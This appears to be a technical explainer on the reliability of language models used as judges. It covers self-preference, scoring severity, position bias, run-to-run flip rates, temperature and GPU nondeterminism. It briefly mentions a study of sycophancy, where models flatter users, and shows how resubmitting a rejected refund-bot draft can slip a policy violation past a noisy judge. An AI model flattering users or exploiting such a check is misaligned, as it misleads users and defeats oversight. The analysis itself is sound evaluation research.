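All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but its gap was only 0.97 places because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, leaving room to move up by only about one place.

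This measure controls for differences in quality between answers but not for differences in judges' preferences. A model that favours a certain structure for medical answers will write answers that way and also rank them highly, whether or not it recognises them as its own. That explanation fits the finding that showing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, by 0.09 places. The study has no completed review by doctors, so it can't show whether the other judges' rankings were more accurate.

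Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. After controlling for quality and the judges' harshness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, self-preference in the average score was 0.003 points. But selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

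These studies suggest that blind self-preference comes mostly from a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. A system that uses the same model as its judge will still tend to get a better result than it would from other judges, and hiding the author's name does little to prevent this. Using a judge from a different family is safer, since Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect of 1.27 places when they compared judges from the same family as the answer's author with judges from other families.

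### Severity

A judge can put outputs in a sensible order and still mark them all too harshly. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this on student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection, which two trained people had already marked.

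*Severity* is how far a judge's scores are, on average, below the human scores. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation can't detect severity, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves it unchanged. The human scores came from practice-essay websites that don't document their raters, so they may themselves be too high or too low, but that wouldn't change the spread between judges.

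The next table divides the variance of the ENEM scores by source.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Overall severity of each judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Differences in severity between topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |

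Running a judge repeatedly reduces only the 1,877 in the last row. The three judge-related sources above it total 7,764 and recur on every run. If an evaluator picks one of these judges at random and runs it once, that judge's score for an essay will typically differ from the average of all such judges by about 98 points (the square root of 7,764 + 1,877). With unlimited runs, the difference would still be about 88 points. Averaging all 12 judges would still leave an error, because their average score is nearly 90 points below the human one.

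The judges were nevertheless very consistent. Sunkavalli measured consistency with a coefficient that compares the variance between essays with the variance between runs. Nine judges reached the target of 0.80 with one run and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but changed severity by at most nine points. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating runs makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

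Trained people differed far less in severity. On the four sets of ASAP essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. The best judge's error was smaller than the human raters' typical difference on one set and larger on the other three.

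The results were less clear for *halo*, the tendency for an overall impression to influence every sub-score. The planned comparison suggested that judges might show more halo than trained people, but a follow-up on the same essays and criteria suggested they might show less. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the cheaper judges.

Changing to a newer model also changed the severity in all five comparisons, by more than chance could explain.

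| Change of judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see its students' marks fall by 133 points even if their essays were equally good. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, which would have made such changes hard to notice. All the models ran on Amazon's servers, so changes in the serving software may explain some of the shifts.

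Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

Severity is easier to correct than the other errors because an evaluator can estimate it from a few human marks and subtract it. A correction based on ten marked essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, and one based on 100 reduced it to 160. The remaining error is large because judges also disagree about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. In a yes-or-no judge, too much severity lowers specificity, so an evaluator can also detect it with the labelled outputs used for validation.

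### Consistent judges that are wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared the consistency of two small judges with their accuracy. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average score of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because the people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Llama 3 8B's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

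Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had both the worst position bias and the highest test-retest reliability (0.992). On JudgeBench, its reliability was 0.979, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict for 36.7% of pairs.

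## How token sampling changes a verdict from run to run

Token sampling makes a judge return different verdicts on identical input, whereas position bias and severity push it the same way on every run. How often the verdict changes depends on the temperature, how close the decision is, and whether the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### A verdict in a single token

Suppose a judge answers with one token, "pass" or "fail", and the logit of "pass" is higher by a gap g. With only two options, the softmax formula reduces to

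p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where p is the probability of "pass" and T is the temperature. Two runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

rerun disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Many studies instead report the *flip rate*, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. With two verdicts and many runs, the flip rate approaches 1 − p when "pass" is more likely. The table shows both measures for a gap of 1.

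| Temperature | Probability of "pass" | Flip rate | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the judge's majority verdict, while rerun disagreement is how often two runs differ from each other. Rerun disagreement is higher because either run may depart from the majority, and it is almost twice the flip rate when flips are rare. The two are equal only when the judge is perfectly consistent or evenly split. Someone who wants to know how often a second run would contradict the first needs rerun disagreement.

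Rerun disagreement depends only on g/T, the ratio of the gap to the temperature. A gap of 5 at temperature 1 gives a disagreement of 1.3%, so sampling hardly affects clear cases. But a gap of 0.1 at temperature 0.1 gives 39%, the same as a gap of 1 at temperature 1. A low temperature therefore makes verdicts more consistent on most items, but the closest calls still vary from run to run.

A second setting, *top-p*, can hide some of the variation. It keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to reach a chosen total probability. Li and colleagues set this total to 0.95 in their temperature experiments. At that setting and temperature 1, a one-token verdict with a gap of 3 would never change, because "pass" alone has a probability above 0.95.

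### When the judge reasons first

If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of a verdict v is, as noted earlier, a weighted average over the possible reasoning paths r:

p(v) = Σ_r p(r) p(v | r)

Here p(r) is the probability that the judge writes path r, and p(v | r) is the probability of verdict v after that path.

Suppose a judge is checking whether one of the refund bot's answers breaks the policy. At temperature 1, it starts with an ambiguous phrase in the answer with probability 0.4, and then always ends in "fail". It starts with the policy text or the customer's question with probability 0.3 each, and then always ends in "pass". The judge therefore passes the answer 60% of the time.

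Greedy decoding gives the opposite result. If the three paths differ in their first token, the judge always picks the most probable token and fails the answer on every run, even though most samples from the same model would pass it. The other two paths both end in a pass, but greedy decoding doesn't compare the paths' final verdicts.

At an intermediate temperature T, if the first token is the only real choice, the probability of each path is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T.

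| Temperature | Probability of "fail" | Probability of "pass" | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The majority verdict switches from "pass" to "fail" at a temperature of about 0.42. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 to get steadier verdicts would leave the judge as noisy as before and reverse its usual verdict. Temperature can therefore change the majority verdict as well as the spread of verdicts. The example doesn't establish which verdict is right, so greedy decoding could just as easily be the better choice on another answer.

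In practice, a judge's reasoning runs to hundreds of tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Most of these differences don't affect the verdict, but a longer explanation is more likely to include a close choice between tokens that lead to different verdicts.

### Fifty repeats of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured flip rates on 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. For each task, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared an answer by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-4o. Each judge made every comparison 50 times, an unusually high number, at temperature 1 and could declare a tie.

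The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall, but it varied widely by task. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 tasks (28%), while GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks and GPT-4.1-mini never changed it on ten. The median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, respectively. Both judges were consistent on knowledge and roleplay tasks but differed on others. On the two ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%.

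The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task. Its most common verdict, a tie, came up in 22 of the 50 runs. The judge had three options, so choosing at random would give a flip rate of about 67%. Yagubyan calls the 56% rate worse than a fair 50/50 split, but that comparison assumes only two options.

Nearly one in five verdicts would change on a rerun. Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven would, but this treats the flip rate as the rate at which two runs disagree. Applying 2f(1 − f) to each task's published flip rate f gives an average disagreement of about 18% for both judges, and splitting the minority votes between two other verdicts can only raise this.

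These rates are high partly because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10. The two judges are also small, dated models from the same company.

### Flips that sampling may not have caused

A more serious problem with the study is that Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between repeats, so the flip rate combines the effects of token sampling and position bias. Suppose a judge has no randomness and always picks whichever answer comes first. Over 50 repeats in random order, it will pick each answer about 25 times, for a flip rate of nearly 50%.

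Yagubyan uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, which makes it harder to separate the two causes. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, and Yagubyan presents this as a position bias. But on many tasks the judge chose "A" in all 50 runs. If "A" meant the first position, the judge would have ignored the answers on those tasks, including factual ones. More likely, "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer. The 21 out of 29 would then measure a preference for that model's answers, perhaps including some self-preference, and any position bias would be hidden in the flip rates.

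Yagubyan also repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero, and the same confound affects those results. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven tasks, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, whose arithmetic can indeed vary between runs. But we would also expect a flip rate of 50% from a deterministic judge that always chose the answer in the same position on that task.

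Flip rates from 10 and 50 repeats are also not quite comparable. The most common verdict in a small sample partly reflects luck, which makes the flip rate too low. A judge that is evenly split between two verdicts has an average flip rate of 44% with 50 repeats and 38% with 10, so the fall at temperature zero is probably a little exaggerated. Measuring the share of all pairs of runs that disagree avoids this problem, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. An evaluator can separate the effect of sampling from that of position by repeating the judgement with the answers in a fixed order, then swapping them and repeating it again.

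Yagubyan also tested two prompts that asked for the same decision in different words, running each 20 times on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even a majority of 20 runs can vary when a task is close. The second prompt also told the judge to "think step by step", and its verdicts generally varied more from run to run. This is consistent with reasoning adding more points where runs can diverge, though the prompts' wording differed in other ways too.

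### Six temperatures and ten seeds

Li and colleagues published a larger experiment in March 2026 that avoids the problem of random order. They tested judges at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and ran every judgement ten times with different random seeds. They used 350 items from MT-Bench with human labels and 150 from MMLU-Pro with labels from GPT-5.4.

They measure consistency as the share of consecutive runs that give the same verdict, so 1 minus that share estimates how often reruns disagree. The table shows this estimate for MT-Bench, with the direct and reasoning prompts described earlier.

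| Form of judging | Prompt | Qwen3-Next-80B, T = 0.01 | Qwen3-Next-80B, T = 1 | Gemma 3 27B, T = 0.01 | Gemma 3 27B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Direct | 2% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Pairwise comparison | Reasoning | 6% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Single-answer grading | Direct | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Single-answer grading | Reasoning | 9% | 18% | 6% | 18% |
| Reference-guided grading | Direct | 6% | 11% | 0% | 2% |
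| Reference-guided grading | Reasoning | 10% | 16% | 4% | 10% |

With reasoning, rerun disagreement was higher in every comparison and rose more between the two temperatures. Parse failures can't explain this for Gemma, which had none at either temperature. The form of judging mattered even more, since single-answer grading had the largest increases for both models. In that form, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and the higher score wins, so a one-point change in either score can turn a win into a tie.

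Some disagreement between runs remained at a temperature of 0.01, where sampling should matter only if the top two tokens have almost identical logits. A long explanation may contain a few such near-ties, and small differences in server arithmetic can also change which token is chosen.

Agreement with the human labels barely moved. Between temperatures of 0.01 and 1, it changed by no more than two percentage points in any row of the table. This looks odd next to an 18% rerun disagreement, but a simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the judge's more likely verdict is correct on a share a of the items, and it gives that verdict with probability p on every item. Its expected agreement is

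a p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If a is 0.6 and p falls from 1 to 0.9, rerun disagreement rises from zero to 18%, but agreement falls only from 60% to 58% because the judge also gets some verdicts right that it used to get wrong. For a judge with an a of 0.95, the same change would lower agreement from 95% to 86%. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, since a good judge tends to be least certain on the items it gets wrong. Still, agreement on MT-Bench stayed flat partly because these judges matched the human label only about 50% to 60% of the time.

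Agreement was less stable on MMLU-Pro, where it fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for Qwen3-Next-80B with direct single-answer grading, the largest drop at temperatures up to 1.

Above temperature 1, the judges also got worse at giving readable verdicts. At a temperature of 3, Qwen3-Next-80B failed to give one in 37% of its reference-guided judgements with reasoning on MT-Bench, and its agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.45. Since an unreadable reply counts as a disagreement, much of that fall may come from formatting.

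Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that high-temperature judges analyse answers more thoroughly, while low-temperature judges focus on one salient point. Their evidence is a handful of printed replies. In one case, the judge compared two wrong answers to a question about the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. It preferred the second answer at temperatures of 0.01 and 2. At 3, Li and colleagues report a tie, but in the printed explanation the judge still ends by preferring the second answer. This mismatch between the reasoning and the verdict doesn't suggest better judgement. They also suggest using a low-temperature model to correct a high-temperature judge's output, but they didn't test this.

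### Earlier measurements

The problem was known before these studies. Yagubyan calls *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) the most directly comparable earlier work.

In the same year, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions. They ran each judgement 100 times at five temperatures and kept the order of the answers fixed. To summarise the results they used *McDonald's omega*, a coefficient from psychometrics:

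ω = (Σ λ_i)² / [(Σ λ_i)² + Σ θ_ii + 2 Σ_{i<j} θ_ij]

The formula treats each of the n repeats as a noisy measurement of one underlying judgement. The *loading* λ_i measures how strongly repeat i reflects that judgement, θ_ii is the variance of its error, and θ_ij is the covariance between the errors of repeats i and j, which is zero if the errors are independent. Omega is the share of the variance in the summed repeats that comes from the underlying judgement.

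At temperature zero, omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark. At the other four temperatures, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 and did not consistently rise or fall with temperature. Between temperatures of 0.25 and 1, omega fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for Gemma 1.1 7B on the reading benchmark SQuAD, but rose from 0.66 to 0.71 for Llama 3 8B on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

These values are hard to interpret. If all the repeats have equal loadings and independent errors, the formula becomes

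ω = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two single runs. With 100 repeats, even a weak correlation of 0.1 would give an omega of 0.92. An omega of 0.6 would require a correlation of about 0.015, meaning that the verdicts were almost random, which is difficult to believe at a temperature of 0.25. The software may have calculated something different from the formula. The samples were also tiny, since one question per category gives only eight for MT-Bench, and the letters A to E have no natural order for a correlation to use.

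Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's argument about temperature zero is more convincing. They warn of "fixed randomness", where a judge repeats one draw from its distribution and the repetition looks like reliability. In the example with three reasoning paths, omega would be 1 for the greedy verdict, even though most samples disagree with it.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They ran three larger open models as judges, three times each, at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judges decided whether news summaries were consistent with their source articles, a yes-or-no property much like the one in the earlier summary example. The test set, SummaC, had 5,212 human-labeled summaries. The accuracy columns show balanced accuracy and, where there were several runs, the standard deviation between them.

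| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, no sampling | Accuracy, majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 79.2% | 80.6% |

A single greedy verdict, produced without sampling, seems to have been about as accurate as one sampled at random. Greedy accuracy was at most 0.7 points below the average sampled run, or about one standard deviation, which is too small a difference to support Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance. The majority vote was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than greedy decoding, so on some summaries greedy decoding must have given a verdict that most samples rejected, and the majority was right more often in those cases.

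The low alphas may partly come from the prompt, which required judges to mark a summary as inconsistent if it left out key points. Nearly every summary leaves something out, and how much it can omit is a matter of opinion, so there would be many close calls. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding ten examples changed alpha by less than 0.02 for all three models. Two of the models reason before answering anyway, but Llama doesn't, so its result is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning always adds noise.

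The judges were less consistent on MT-Bench, where alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen3 32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons. In each of the other 38.7%, at least two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed, so the average disagreement rate between two runs was at least about 26%. Li and colleagues found a rate of only 4% to 10% for Qwen3-Next-80B in pairwise comparison, even though they used a higher temperature. Qwen3 32B's much longer reasoning may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also used different prompts and samples.

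### Noisy verdicts and stable averages

Two other studies seem to point the other way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders. One score is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers does not properly reverse the verdict. The other counts how many verdicts would have to change before the judge's preferences formed a coherent ranking, with no cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

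These scores hardly changed between runs. Feng and colleagues ran the test ten times with two Qwen3 models, and the first score had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger. They also report that both scores stayed nearly the same across temperatures.

The individual verdicts were fairly stable too. Feng and colleagues repeated each of 800 comparisons 20 times without changing the order of the answers, and found that a single verdict matched the most common one about 97% of the time. That is a flip rate of about 3%, which means two runs of the same comparison would disagree between 3% and 6% of the time. Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6% is more than four times as high. The two studies used different judges and answers, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that changes of order caused some of Yagubyan's flips.

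However, stable SAGE scores are not good evidence of stable verdicts. The first score is an average over 9,750 pairs of answers. If a judge ignored the answers and tossed a coin for every verdict, about half of its verdicts would fail to reverse after a swap, and this share would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 percentage points between runs. Its score would therefore be highly reproducible even though every verdict was random.

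On SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, failed to reverse its verdict on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six answers. These figures combine sampling noise and position bias, which SAGE does not measure separately. When Feng and colleagues told the judges to give a verdict without an explanation, most became less consistent. Reasoning therefore helps on SAGE, but it hurts in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This may be because reasoning reduces position bias while adding sampling noise.

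One remedy is to have the judge write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair of answers. When this was tried, the share of verdicts that failed to reverse fell by 16%. A fixed rubric settles part of the reasoning in advance, so the judge is less free to apply different standards to different pairs.

The second study concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (June 2026), Bohacek, Jain and colleagues had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures.

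| Temperature | Average standard deviation of the scores for one response | Median standard deviation | Rank correlation with the intended level of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The spread of the scores increased about 15-fold, but the ranking was as accurate as before. This is less surprising given that the responses came from three distinct groups: ten from the least sycophantic of seven levels, ten from the neutral level and ten from the most sycophantic, where a typical response might address the user as "Supremely Illustrious Visionary Extraordinaire". The researchers also averaged the five scores for each response before calculating the correlation. An error of half a point in an average will rarely move a response between these groups. It could easily change the order of two responses with similar levels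 of flattery, but the test didn't include such pairs.

The spread between items affects reliability figures for the same reason. When Yagubyan's judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, differences between runs accounted for 45% of the total variance, compared with 8% in the essay-marking study described earlier. Nearly all the answers in Yagubyan's study scored around 9, so even modest noise made up much of the variance. The typical run-to-run deviation was only 0.6 points, but that is still more than the average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points between the two answers the judge was comparing.

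The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. If an evaluator averages N yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, and sampling affects each verdict independently, the variance of the average due to judge sampling is

average of p(1 − p) / N = average rerun disagreement / (2N)

If two runs of a judge disagree on 18% of outputs, the standard deviation of the pass rate across runs is 3 percentage points for 100 outputs and just under 1 point for 1,000. The pass rate varies less than the individual verdicts because changes from pass to fail mostly cancel out changes from fail to pass.

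Yagubyan's "noise budget" estimates 13.6 wrong outcomes per run on a benchmark with 100 comparisons, which Yagubyan considers enough to reverse the order of two systems up to ten points apart. This overstates the risk if the outcomes vary independently. When one system wins 55 of 100 comparisons on average, judge noise at the level Yagubyan measured would then reverse the result in only about 3% of runs. Reversals would be much more common in closer contests.

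Averaging does not protect against the effect in the three-path example. If a lower temperature moves many verdicts in the same direction, the average moves with them, however many outputs the evaluator judges. An evaluator should therefore use one temperature for all the systems in a comparison, and validate the judge at that temperature.

Averages also don't help when each verdict triggers an action. Suppose the refund bot sends a draft to the customer only if a judge passes it. On one draft that breaks the policy, "fail" leads "pass" by a logit gap of 1, so at temperature 1 the judge wrongly passes it about 27% of the time. If the software resubmits the unchanged draft after each rejection, so that it is judged up to four times, it has about a 71% chance of getting through.

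## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

Setting the temperature to zero is the usual way to stop a judge's verdicts from varying, since greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it often doesn't help enough. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a new Tamil language model, used Kimi K3 at temperature zero to decide whether replies to 100 test items were usable. Four passes over the same file of replies gave totals of 57, 46, 49 and 52. Across the last three passes, the verdict varied on 18 of the 100 items, and pairs of these passes disagreed on 12 items on average. The judge saw the replies of several models together in shuffled order, so a different shuffle may have caused some of the changes.

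A verdict can change even when the prompt is identical, because the server's arithmetic varies, the temperature setting never takes effect, or the provider has replaced the model.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a language model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so they have to round sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, illustrates this with three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250.

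Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Every logit takes a very large number of such additions. Programs called *kernels* carry them out on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel can add up a list of numbers on one of the GPU's cores, or it can split the list into parts, add up each part on a different core and combine the results. Servers process many users' requests together in a *batch* because this is much more efficient. A large batch has enough lists to keep every core busy without splitting them, but with a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits the lists, which changes the order of addition.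 The logits for one request therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a row of a matrix product came out differently when calculated alone than when calculated with 2,047 other rows. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that the variation comes from the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same replies, but a single user can't arrange this because the other requests come from other users.

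The missing property is *batch invariance*, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

### How a rounding error changes a verdict

These differences are tiny, and most have no effect. A small error in either logit won't change a greedy verdict if "pass" has a logit of 7.3 and "fail" has 4.1, but it can if the two are almost equal. Each later token also depends on the ones before it, so two replies that first differ in one word can have little in common after that.

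Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the large open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

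Both continuations are true, and a judge's verdict would often stay the same despite a difference like this. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured how often differences in wording lead to a different result. Rane ran Qwen3 4B at temperature zero in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, on 3,380 questions in maths, general knowledge and coding. When Rane restarted the program and asked the same questions again, 24.56% of the texts changed, but only 1.38% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

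On one maths problem, the model correctly answered 26 in three separate runs. Rane then turned on prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way. In exact arithmetic, this would make no difference. The new text matched the old text for the first 46% of its characters, then added one word to a sentence that restated the problem, and ended with the answer 13.

Outcomes changed much more often when answers were long. Rane tested seven features such as prefix caching, one at a time. They changed the outcome on 4.5% to 6.5% of the questions in the hardest maths set, where answers could run to 4,096 tokens, but on at most 0.41% of the multiple-choice knowledge questions. About 70% of the changes came from the 10% of questions on which the model's choices between tokens were closest. Rane tested a model that answers questions, not one that judges answers, but the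 same mechanism should apply to judges that write long explanations.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested language models as judges of safety, found that some changed their votes between runs at temperature zero. It argues that such a small amount of noise can change a vote only if the judge rates the two answers almost equally, so a changed vote may just mean that the answers are similarly safe. This argument is convincing for a judge that gives its verdict immediately, but less so for one that reasons first, because a close choice early in the reasoning can decide the verdict, as in the earlier example with three paths. In both cases, the variation shows that one run isn't enough, and *Safer or Luckier?* recommends averaging the results of repeated runs.

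### Kernels that ignore the rest of the batch

Kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, solve this problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in a language model that involve long sums. The hardest was *attention*, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 when the GPU has spare capacity and into fewer parts when it is busy. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens, so it splits this text into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

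LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* builds on this work in SGLang, another open-source program for serving models. In tests with 50 trials each, SGLang's ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and its deterministic mode produced only one in each test. SGLang also makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero by generating the random noise from a number called a *seed*, so the same prompt and seed always give the same sample. An evaluator can therefore run a judge at temperature 1 with seeds 1 to 10, and someone else can later reproduce all ten verdicts.

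In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it could not split a model across more than two GPUs. It was also slow enough that its developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

By November 2026, vLLM 0.33 had a setting for batch invariance. Rane turned it on and repeated the whole experiment. Restarting the program, reordering the requests and turning on each of the seven features changed none of the 3,380 texts. The table shows the reported costs.

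| Source | Test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 1,000 short replies from Qwen3 8B | 112% (55 seconds instead of 26) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention kernel | The same | 62% (42 seconds instead of 26) |
| LMSYS | 256 requests of various lengths to Qwen3 8B | 34% on average |
| Rane | 3,380 questions to Qwen3 4B | about 4% |

The overhead has probably fallen a lot, but the tests used different models, GPUs and workloads, so the table can't show by how much. Rane calls the 4% figure only indicative, because other work was running on the same GPU. It would also be risky to assume an overhead this low for a very large model that runs on many GPUs.

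Batch invariance doesn't protect against every numerical change. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a different GPU or software version may give different values. Rane also found that storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at 8-bit precision to save memory changed 3.9% of the outcomes, even with batch-invariant kernels.

A judge that runs on an evaluator's own computer may be nearly repeatable without special kernels, because other users' requests don't share its batches. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) ran 15 combinations of model and task three times each on a desktop workstation at temperature zero. Twelve got the same score all three times, and the other three varied by a single violation. The text could still have differed between runs with the same score, but this much repeatability would be enough for most evaluations.

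Someone who uses a judge through a company's API can't choose the kernels. Those who can choose batch-invariant kernels may still get the "fixed randomness" that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn of, because a judge that gives "pass" and "fail" nearly equal probability will return the same verdict every time.

### Temperature settings that never take effect

Sometimes the temperature is not zero. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source code for safety evaluations. The code requested pass-or-fail verdicts from a language model without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail.

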